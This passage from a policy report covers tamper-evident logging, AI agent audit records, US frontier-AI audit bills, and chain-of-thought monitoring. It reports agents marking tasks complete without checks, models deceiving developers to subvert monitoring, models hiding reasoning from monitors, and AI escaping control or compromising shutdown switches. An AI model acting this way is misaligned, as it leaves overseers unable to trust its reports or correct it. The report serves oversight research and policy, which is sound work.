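A more careful forger would recalculate the rest of the chain. The second hash becomes 710 and the third becomes (710 + 45) × 37 = 27,935, or 935. The forged log is then consistent, and an auditor who sees only this version has no reason to doubt it. But an outsider who had written down the original final hash, 825, would notice that the log ends in 935.

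The forger can defeat the toy hash by also changing the third payment from £45 to £15. The last calculation then becomes (710 + 15) × 37 = 26,825, and the chain ends in 825 again. Real hashes are designed to prevent this. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a substitute entry that would restore the original hash.

So the chain is of limited use against the company that owns it until an outsider, such as a regulator, a customer or a public register, holds a copy of the latest hash. The hash is only 32 bytes and reveals practically nothing about the log, so the company has little reason to refuse. If the company deposits a hash every midnight, it has until midnight to rewrite that day's entries. Depositing one every minute would leave it very little time to do so. A dishonest company might also keep two logs and deposit a hash from each with different people, who would discover this only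 if they compared the hashes.

### Twenty hashes for a million entries

An auditor who wants to check one entry in a hash chain must compute the final hash from that entry and every later one. The later entries may contain other people's data.

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, solves this by combining the hashes in pairs. For a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the computer first hashes each entry. It then combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another. Finally, it combines these two into a single hash, called the root, which the company deposits with an outsider.

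To prove that C is in the log without revealing A, B or D, the company gives the auditor entry C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, combines that with the hash for A and B, and compares the answer with the deposited root. If the two match, C was in the log when the company made the deposit.

Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so doubling the log adds only one hash to a proof. A log of four entries needs a proof of two hashes, and a log of eight needs three. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so a company can prove that an entry belongs to a log of one million with about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

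The company still chooses which entries to reveal. If an auditor asks for every payment over £500 and receives three, each with a valid proof, the proofs show that those three payments are in the log, but not that there were no others. To check for others, the auditor needs to search the whole log or choose entries at random.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

Cryptography can show that nobody has changed a log's entries since the company deposited the hash. An investigator also needs to know whether the entries are true and whether any relevant event is missing. A digital signature similarly shows who approved a record and that nobody has altered it since. But as Kainan and Hershman (2026) write in *Agentic process evidence*, a valid signature does not show that the record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true.

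Volkswagen could have stored false emissions readings in a flawless hash chain. The chain would have proved that the company had not changed the readings since recording them, which would have made the log look more trustworthy without making it more accurate. The same problem could arise with Arkin's drone even if nobody were dishonest, because its log would preserve any mistake its sensors made.

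Ensuring that a log is complete is difficult because a hash can protect only what reaches the log. If the agent in the earlier example made a fourth payment through an account that the logger didn't cover, the three-entry chain would still be valid. Numbering the entries reveals a gap if someone later removes one from the middle, but it doesn't reveal an event that was never logged. The UN's lane-keeping rule offers a better safeguard by forbidding a car to drive itself while its log is down. Even that helps only if the logger covers every way the system can act.

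The most reliable way to check that a log is complete and true is to compare it with a second record that the company does not control. The bank's statement would show the agent's fourth payment, just as the West Virginia engineers' instruments showed what the Volkswagens emitted. A legal duty to keep a tamper-evident log would therefore be more useful if auditors could also obtain records from the banks, cloud companies and customers that the system dealt with.

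### What real agent logs contain

These problems may affect the logs that AI agents already produce. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software between April and October 2026. The sessions contained 102,233 raw records and 20,577 uses of tools, such as editing a file or running a test.

They first compared what the agents claimed with what the logs could support. They estimate that in about 23 per cent of the episodes in which an agent edited code, no independent check followed the last edit (plausible range 17 to 36 per cent). The agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, and for 186 of them (58 per cent) the log contained no check between the edit and the claim. The work may still have been correct, but an auditor who relied on the word "completed" would often have no evidence for it.

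A smaller error shows why the log must record results as well as requests. The agents tried to make 3,548 changes to files, and 40 never succeeded. A log that recorded each change when it began would have shown all 40 as completed. The remedy is to record each change first as a proposal and confirm it only when the tool reports success.

Short logs would also have missed a lot. In 19 of the 45 sessions, the work spanned more than 24 hours, and almost half of the recorded data lay beyond the two-megabyte limit that the researchers used to represent tools with a bounded history. When one session reused a file from another, the typical gap was 8.8 days, so an investigator who looked only at the previous day would usually miss the session in which the trouble began. Six months of logs would cover such a gap.

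Khan and Kumar K S then built a prototype of a hash-chained ledger with SHA-256. It used a fifth of the space of the raw logs, detected tampering, and could check about 126,000 events per second. At that speed, checking a chain of one million entries would take about eight seconds, so processing time and storage are weak arguments against tamper evidence. The figures on agents' behaviour are less reliable, because they come from one small set of sessions and the classifier that identified checks was sometimes wrong. Still, those errors can't fully explain the large gap between claims and evidence.

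### What a record should include

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a more detailed record for agents that write code. It links each finished change to the sessions that produced it, so an investigator can trace faulty code back to the agent's log. They want the log to be as complete as possible, including the prompts, the agent's chain of thought (the text it writes while reasoning), its replies, and every tool call with its result.

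The compulsory fields are much more modest. A session log must have:

- an identifier for the session
- the name and version of the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools
- at least one event, with an identifier, a type and a time

The signed statement about the finished work must also name an accountable owner, identify the result by its digital fingerprint, and give the start and end times and the outcome. But the format doesn't require the session log to identify the model or the statement to name human reviewers. A record could meet the format's requirements and still leave an investigator unable to tell which model acted or whether anyone checked its work. The robot black box draft has a similar weakness.

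The proposal's most useful feature may be its final check, in which the company's systems would refuse to release code whose record was missing or failed verification. Deleting the record would therefore stop the code from being released. Kainan and Hershman also want to keep the logs out of the agent's reach. This precaution has a practical basis, because a review they cite of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident found spoofed tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. They describe the system's components but do not report using it in practice.

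The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and governments helped to prepare, has the most ambitious list. Its companion report on AI agents makes auditability one of ten principles, defined as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning traces that show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Deployers should protect the log against tampering and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

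A list of rejected plans comes closer to a record of ethical judgement than anything in Article 12. If an agent considered deleting a customer's files to save time and decided against it, an auditor could learn a good deal from that entry. But like the "reason" field in a robot's log, the entry can be false even if no one has altered it.

Bengio and colleagues also write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive. For the EU this is only partly right, because Article 12 itself requires only that the logs be automatic.

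### Keeping the log and protecting the people in it

A more detailed agent log can do more damage if it leaks. In 16 of the 45 sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, a total of 1,326 records contained text that looked like passwords or access keys. Someone who stole those logs might have been able to break into the systems the agents had worked on. Logs from hiring tools or medical systems would also contain personal details of people who never agreed to an audit.

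European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The amended AI Act confirms that this law continues to apply, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. A company might therefore argue that privacy law requires it to delete the entries an investigator wants. This argument will sometimes be a pretext, and an auditor may struggle to tell when it is.

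One reply is to record less. The Soei ledger leaves out prompts, reasoning, commands and tool outputs, and it contained none of the passwords. An auditor could still see that an agent changed a file at 15:10 and ran no test afterwards, but not what the user had asked for or what the agent had written. The auditor would need both to judge whether the agent had done what its user intended, so a ledger without content suits a compliance audit better than an investigation into misalignment.

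A company can also store the content separately and put only its hash in the chain. If an applicant has a right to have her file deleted, the company deletes the file and leaves the hash. The chain remains valid, and an auditor can see that a file once existed at that point. However, someone could recover a deleted telephone number by hashing every possible number and comparing the results with the log. The standard remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, to the data before hashing it, and to delete the salt along with the file. After that, nobody can test guesses against the hash.

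A third option is to keep different parts of the log for different lengths of time. A company could store times, versions and hashes for several years, delete the content after six months, and stop all deletion as soon as someone reports a serious incident. Crash recorders do something similar when they lock an entry after an airbag fires. But harm from AI is often less obvious than a car crash. The rejected job applicant might take a year to find out that other women had the same experience, and by then the company would have deleted the content.

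Her case also shows that privacy and accountability are not always opposed, because the person recorded in a log may be the one who most needs it kept. This problem also arises in the amended Act's rules on bias, which allow providers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, and they must record why they needed it. An auditor who arrived after the deletion could read that explanation but could not repeat the test on the same data.

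## American laws and bills on audits of frontier developers

The EU's logging rule leaves out most frontier models, but American lawmakers have started with the companies that train them. They mostly require these companies to produce documents: a safety plan, a report on each new model, and a notice when something goes badly wrong. Three states have passed laws of this kind, and from 2028 Illinois will also require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Members of Congress and the governor of California have proposed stronger measures, some of which would put evaluators inside the companies, but none had become law by early December 2026.

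### One template in three states

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should write, publish and carry out safety frameworks. California's SB 53 was the first law to require this. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois act's definitions, thresholds and structure closely match those of the other two.

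California and New York place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, issue a report with each new model, summarise their risk assessments and report serious incidents. California allows 15 days for an incident report, and New York allows 72 hours.

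| Law | In force | What an outside auditor must conclude | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No audit required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No audit required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Whether the developer complied | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

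*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Singer and colleagues argue that AI changes too quickly for legislators to set detailed rules, but that waiting for better evidence could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets AI companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They recommend that California strengthen these checks, because the state still needs more evaluators and has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

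Redacted evidence is difficult to check. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets, security details and anything that would endanger the public, as long as it explains the redactions and keeps the originals for five years. No outsider has a standing right to read those originals. The Illinois bill sets rules on access, reporting, retention and publication for its audits, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026).

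The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as a move from transparency to verification. The move is real but limited, because the audit is a compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor will struggle to find a breach if a developer's framework promises only "appropriate" monitoring. The penalty is also small, since a first fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

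### Who may audit in California

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not yet require audits. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in autumn 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry for people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that governments license or designate to assess AI developers and their models for safety and risk.

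Roughly, AB 1405 deals with compliance and SB 813 with adequacy. An auditor on the AB 1405 register checks a system against a legal requirement, while a verification organisation under SB 813 has to judge how dangerous something is, for which there may be no written requirement. In September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, directing state agencies to implement both laws sooner than planned.

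A registry of auditors makes it harder for a company to present a friendly consultant's review as an audit, but it doesn't ensure that auditors are competent or have anything to inspect.

### Promises to monitor, but no duty to

None of the three frontier laws requires a monitor inside the model or the retention of its logs, which would make that inspection easier. The California Legislature's *SB 53* contains neither requirement, LegiScan's summary of the Illinois act lists neither, and New York's amended law follows the same template.

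SB 53's incident-reporting rules rely on developers monitoring their models. Under the law, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. But developers have to report only the incidents they discover, so a company that monitors its models closely will file more reports than one that hardly looks, and will appear more dangerous.

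SB 53 could indirectly require a monitor, because it obliges a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. A developer that promises in its framework to screen its agents' actions and then doesn't has broken the law. In Illinois, an auditor would check for such breaches. But because these promises are binding, developers have a reason to promise less. Whether these laws lead to more monitoring will depend on how specific a commitment regulators and customers can persuade developers to make.

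### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

The most detailed federal proposal, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925, checks compliance and adequacy separately. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sets up the two checks as follows.

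| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered (figures for the previous 36 months) | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A licensed independent verification organisation |
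| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| What it concludes | Whether the developer substantially complied with its own framework | Whether the framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation are good enough |
| What the developer must keep | The unredacted report, for as long as a model is deployed plus five years | The unredacted report and the material behind it, for five years |

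The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* presents the supporters' argument that this design lets Congress leave technical standards out of the statute and have specialists update them. A licence applicant must tell the Under Secretary which benchmarks and methods it would use and how it would keep them current. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate.

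To be legally "good enough", a developer's mitigation must ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Only certain causes count, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

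The FRONTIER test is much looser than the risk ceilings in *Affirmative safety*. Suppose a model promises $100 billion of benefits and carries a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the benefits outweigh it and the model could pass. The same model would exceed the illustrative ceiling in *Affirmative safety* for a sudden economic shock, which is 1 in 1,000. The FRONTIER test also depends on an estimate of the benefits, which will usually come from the developer.

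*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares the adequacy assessment to a crash test of the product itself. The comparison is accurate in that the assessor doesn't simply take the company's plan as the standard. But every car in a crash test hits the same kind of barrier at a set speed, whereas two verification organisations could hold licences for quite different methods.

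### What happens after a bad assessment

The verification organisation sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it. Within 14 days, the developer must describe in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The organisation then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

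The bill is less forceful when an assessment finds problems that fall short of an emergency. It fines a very large developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verification organisation, refusing it access or misleading the government in its response to the report, but not for failing the assessment. The Under Secretary could later write rules on when correction becomes compulsory. Without such rules, a developer could give a weak answer to a bad report and face mainly embarrassment.

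The duty to keep the assessment's supporting material isn't on the list either. The list does include the subsection just before it, which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and which a developer can hardly violate, so the drafters may have cited the wrong subsection. As the text stands, the US attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to keep its records but could not seek a fine if the developer threw them away.

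The two checks also differ in the access they allow. Compliance auditors and verification organisations may both have access to unredacted records, staff and systems as far as their work reasonably requires. But a developer may stop a compliance auditor from copying or removing material, and may restrict its note-taking. A verification organisation can be subject only to "narrowly tailored" security rules. It must state in its report any material limit on its access and keep its evidence for five years, and the government can read that evidence on request. It is unclear whether officials get the full compliance audit report, because one provision gives them a redacted version while another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

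The bill's provisions on frameworks, audits and verification do not require a monitor or general retention of a model's logs. The bill comes closer to requiring them than the state laws do, because its adequacy assessment covers "risk-monitoring" and extends to models that a developer uses only internally. A verification organisation could conclude that a developer without a working monitor is inadequately protected. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include logs.

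Trahan has since revised the bill, which originally would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revised bill would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Illinois could then keep its audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the revision still sets no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December.

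### Licences and evaluators inside the company

Two newer federal proposals go further. The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would mainly add a requirement that developers get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already operates. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent verification organisations for the assessments.

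The SAFE AI Act would instead have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when a model took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The bill's sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline, in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and then a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three bills.

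The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The Commerce Secretary could halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. This delay is the draft's main weakness, because a developer could release several generations of models in that time.

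Evaluators embedded at a company could learn things that a visiting auditor cannot. They could check a monitor when nobody had prepared for an inspection, and they would hear about it if engineers complained that the monitor was slowing them down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed similar access. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his outline of 30 November includes independent evaluators with "employee-like access", mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use, and government power to block unsafe models.

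Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to think like them. Much depends on who pays the evaluators, who can remove them, and whether they may report what they see without the company's consent. SAFE addresses the question of pay by making them government evaluators. Outside evaluators bound by an employee's duty of confidentiality would be of little use to anyone outside the company, even if they had an employee's access.

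Anthropic's earlier draft bill, which Politico published in October, relied on a lighter form of outside evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from their developer's controls.

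Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. FRONTIER uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for its emergency orders, but it covers more kinds of weapon and has government-licensed assessors judge adequacy. Under Anthropic's draft, as Bot Mutiny describes it, an evaluator must report an imminent danger to the government within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Under FRONTIER, the 72 hours begin when the verification organisation reaches its conclusion about the danger. An evaluator who found an imminent risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could therefore wait seven weeks longer to report it under Anthropic's draft.

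Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies it had been advocating since June. Amodei's November outline is much broader. Some critics want more than either. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and thinks slowing its development is not enough.

### California's plan for a shutdown mechanism

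California may act before Congress does. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations titled "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", with advice from Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to Random Lengths News, the state would write baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also report more kinds of incident, and the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input.

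The plan comes closer than any other official proposal here to prescribing a safety component. Companies would need a verified way to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order them to use it in an emergency. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the company's own AIs must be unable to compromise this shutdown switch. Nuclear reactor rules similarly require protection systems to be independent of control systems. The switch is only part of a protection system, though, because someone must first notice the danger, which requires a monitor or an alert employee.

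The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and to keep the ability to stop their systems. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties. These limits might exclude a case like the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which occurred days before the bill and began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model.

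The Californian recommendations need legislation, and the legislature returns on 7 December. Wiblin thinks the prospects are good because the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses. But he expects that companies might challenge the rules in court.

### An audit needs records made at the time

All these audits examine past conduct, so an auditor can check only what somebody recorded. Suppose a developer in Illinois promises in its framework that a monitor will screen every action its AI agents take inside the company. In February 2028, ten months before the auditor arrives, engineers switch the monitor off for two weeks because false alarms are holding up a training run.

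Without records from February, the auditor finds only a written policy and a monitor that works in December. Testing the monitor then doesn't show how well it detected bad conduct in February. The engineers may have left or forgotten, and those who remember have a reason to play down what happened. The company may also have replaced the model, so nobody can test the old one in the same situation. The audit could therefore truthfully report no evidence of a breach, even if one occurred.

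With a log of when the monitor was running, an auditor would find the gap in minutes. If the company had also kept a record of the agents' actions, the auditor could run the monitor on the two missing weeks and see what it would have flagged. The results would be evidence of how dangerous the breach actually was. The record is useful partly because the company made it before anyone knew which two weeks would matter. An account written after an accident by people who know what they are accused of deserves less trust.

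By the same argument, companies should keep logs for at least a full audit cycle plus the time the audit takes. With yearly audits, an event in January can be almost twelve months old when the auditor starts work, so the EU's six-month minimum would leave up to half the year without logs. FRONTIER's five-year rule doesn't solve this, because it covers the material behind an assessment, and a log may be deleted before any assessor asks for it.

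Defenders of the current designs can fairly reply that better auditing can partly substitute for better records. FRONTIER requires ongoing assessment and at least two reports a year, and lets the government demand an extra assessment after a serious incident. An embedded evaluator might have been present when the engineers switched off the monitor. Developers also have a reason to keep evidence, because an auditor may refuse to confirm compliance that they can't demonstrate.

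These points reduce the problem but don't remove it. No evaluator can watch thousands of agents working through the night, so the evaluator also relies on logs. If the company later denies what the evaluator saw, it is the evaluator's word against the company's. And a company that fears what its logs contain might prefer to accept a lukewarm audit.

Concerns about privacy and trade secrets are a good argument for keeping a logging duty narrow. A record of the monitor's version, running times, alerts and any overrides contains little private information and would show whether the monitor was running. Records of the agents' full actions are more sensitive, and a law could require them only for agents working inside the company, where California's planners and FRONTIER identify some of the gravest risks.

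### Cost, scarce assessors and the advantage to large firms

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed parts of the June draft on which FRONTIER is based. A company's complaint about cost is understandable, because it would have to pay for a compliance audit every year and an adequacy assessment at least twice a year, make its engineers available to outsiders, and possibly answer to several states as well.

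Supporters can reply that these duties fall on companies that can afford them. FRONTIER requires the six-monthly assessment only of developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Even at $10 million each, a deliberately high figure, six assessments over that period would cost $60 million, or 0.6 per cent of the minimum spending. Delay could cost more than the fee if a developer had to hold back a finished model. This objection applies much more strongly to MONITOR's approval requirement than to an audit that runs while the company keeps working.

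The shortage of assessors is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a similar framework assumes a private industry of assessors, which would have to be built from scratch. The institute suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers to assess, a government-run service could be faster and more independent. Its warning about CAISI applies to that option too, since mandatory government assessment is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

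The FRONTIER Act addresses some of these problems. The duty to hire a verification organisation would begin a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. Organisations could subcontract specialist work while remaining responsible for it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the market has enough assessors and whether they are independent. The weak point is the starting date, because the adequacy assessments would never start if nobody qualified or if the licensing office were too small to process applications. An article on the forum LessWrong raises the second concern in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

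Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backs the bill, expects a market to solve the problem. Capitol Releases quotes him calling for competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, they would be accountable mainly through their licences. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But victims of a disaster could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be needed to persuade anyone to enter a business where one mistake could cost billions, but it also removes the pressure that lawsuits would put on careless verifiers.

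Frontier developers may need auditors before enough firms offer audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If developers rush to hire, the same few firms could end up with all the clients. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE draft, would avoid that concentration but would need many of the same specialists.

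Audits might also entrench the companies they are meant to control. OpenAI supports FRONTIER, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, that warns of captured regulators and "regulatory moats". A start-up that crosses FRONTIER's lower threshold would have as little as 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor, while its established rivals would already have departments for both.

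The thresholds largely protect newcomers, because a new company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI before the compliance audit applies, and the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. The ban on lowering them reduces safety somewhat. If more efficient training methods let a small company build a dangerous model with less computing power, only Congress could extend the rules to that company.

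Capture is harder to prevent through drafting. The developer chooses and pays its verification organisation, and with about five possible clients, an assessor that loses one may lose a fifth of its market. FRONTIER bars conditional payment for compliance audits and requires conflict-of-interest rules for verification organisations, but neither measure changes the number of clients. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other campaign groups asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and for standards that the government sets and enforces. An assessor that must apply a published standard has less freedom to please a client. Bogen also argues that outside testers cannot change what companies do without support from other tools, which counts against a bill that imposes no fine for failing its central assessment.

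## Monitors for language models: reasoning, internal activity and self-report

None of the American bills specifies what a monitor should examine. Arkin's ethical governor could compare each proposed attack with a written list of constraints, but a language model acts by writing text and computer commands, and nobody can list everything it should not write. Developers have tried three other sources of evidence: the text a model writes while it reasons, the numbers inside the model as it works, and the model's own report of what it did. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports for Reuters that monitoring is a key part of how OpenAI reassures regulators and legislators.

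### Why hard problems push reasoning into text

Most people can multiply 4 by 7 in their heads but need paper to multiply 4,738 by 7,926. Language models have a similar limit. Nearly all frontier models use a design called the transformer, which produces each word by passing information once through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer cannot return to an early one unless the model writes it down as text, which it then reads in at the first layer. If a stack could perform ten steps in a row, the model would have to write down intermediate results at least three times to complete a plan that needed forty.

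A second model can read a language model's chain of thought, the text in which it writes out its reasoning, for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from most of the leading laboratories, gives two reasons why such monitoring might work. On hard tasks the model has to write its reasoning down, and people can usually understand it because the model learned to write from human language. On easier tasks it may still tend to write its reasoning down, even though it doesn't have to.

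Training also makes reasoning models easier to monitor. Developers mostly reward the final answer and ignore how the model reached it, so the model isn't rewarded for keeping a bad intention out of its reasoning. Models that cheat on a task often write phrases such as "Let's hack" before doing so.

But the argument covers only actions that need a lot of reasoning, and an agent can delete a customer's database with one command. Korbak and colleagues point out that even on a hard task, the written reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays inside the model's layers. The absence of an alert is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an alert is of danger.

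### What OpenAI measured in December 2025

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes or does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, to measure it. They fall into three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor must detect whether the hint affected the answer.
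- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that only certain theorems can solve. The monitor must identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome tests use conduct that OpenAI can check independently, such as cheating on a programming task. The monitor must predict whether the model cheated.

OpenAI's summary score multiplies the detection rate by the share of acceptable conduct that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that detects 90 per cent of the bad cases and flags 20 per cent of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, so the score is a better target for a regulator than the detection rate alone.

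In almost every environment, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI also followed two of its large training runs and found that reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful answers, did not noticeably reduce monitorability. Most models did well overall, but monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

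OpenAI also used the evaluations to estimate what developers give up to make a model easier to monitor. It trained a family of models, using up to a hundred times more computing power in initial training for some than for others, and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But it used more computing power per answer and was sometimes slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". The estimate is rough because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model didn't fit the trend.

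OpenAI warned that its tests might be unrealistic, that models might recognise them as tests, and that much larger training runs could change the result. Two training runs cannot establish how the next generation of models will behave.

### GPT-6 Astra writes down less

Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often wrote shorter reasoning and sometimes wrote none. In several tests, most of the difference in monitorability disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length. In others it remained, because Astra gave a plausible independent justification for an answer that the test had influenced.

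Astra also depends less on written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the difficulty, expressed in time, of the mathematical problems each model could solve without writing any reasoning. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and Sol reached 3.6. Models still need to write out their reasoning when a problem is hard enough, as Korbak and colleagues described, but the problem now has to be much harder.

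OpenAI's models have also gained more control over their reasoning. OpenAI gave them ordinary questions along with an instruction about how to reason, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, against 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

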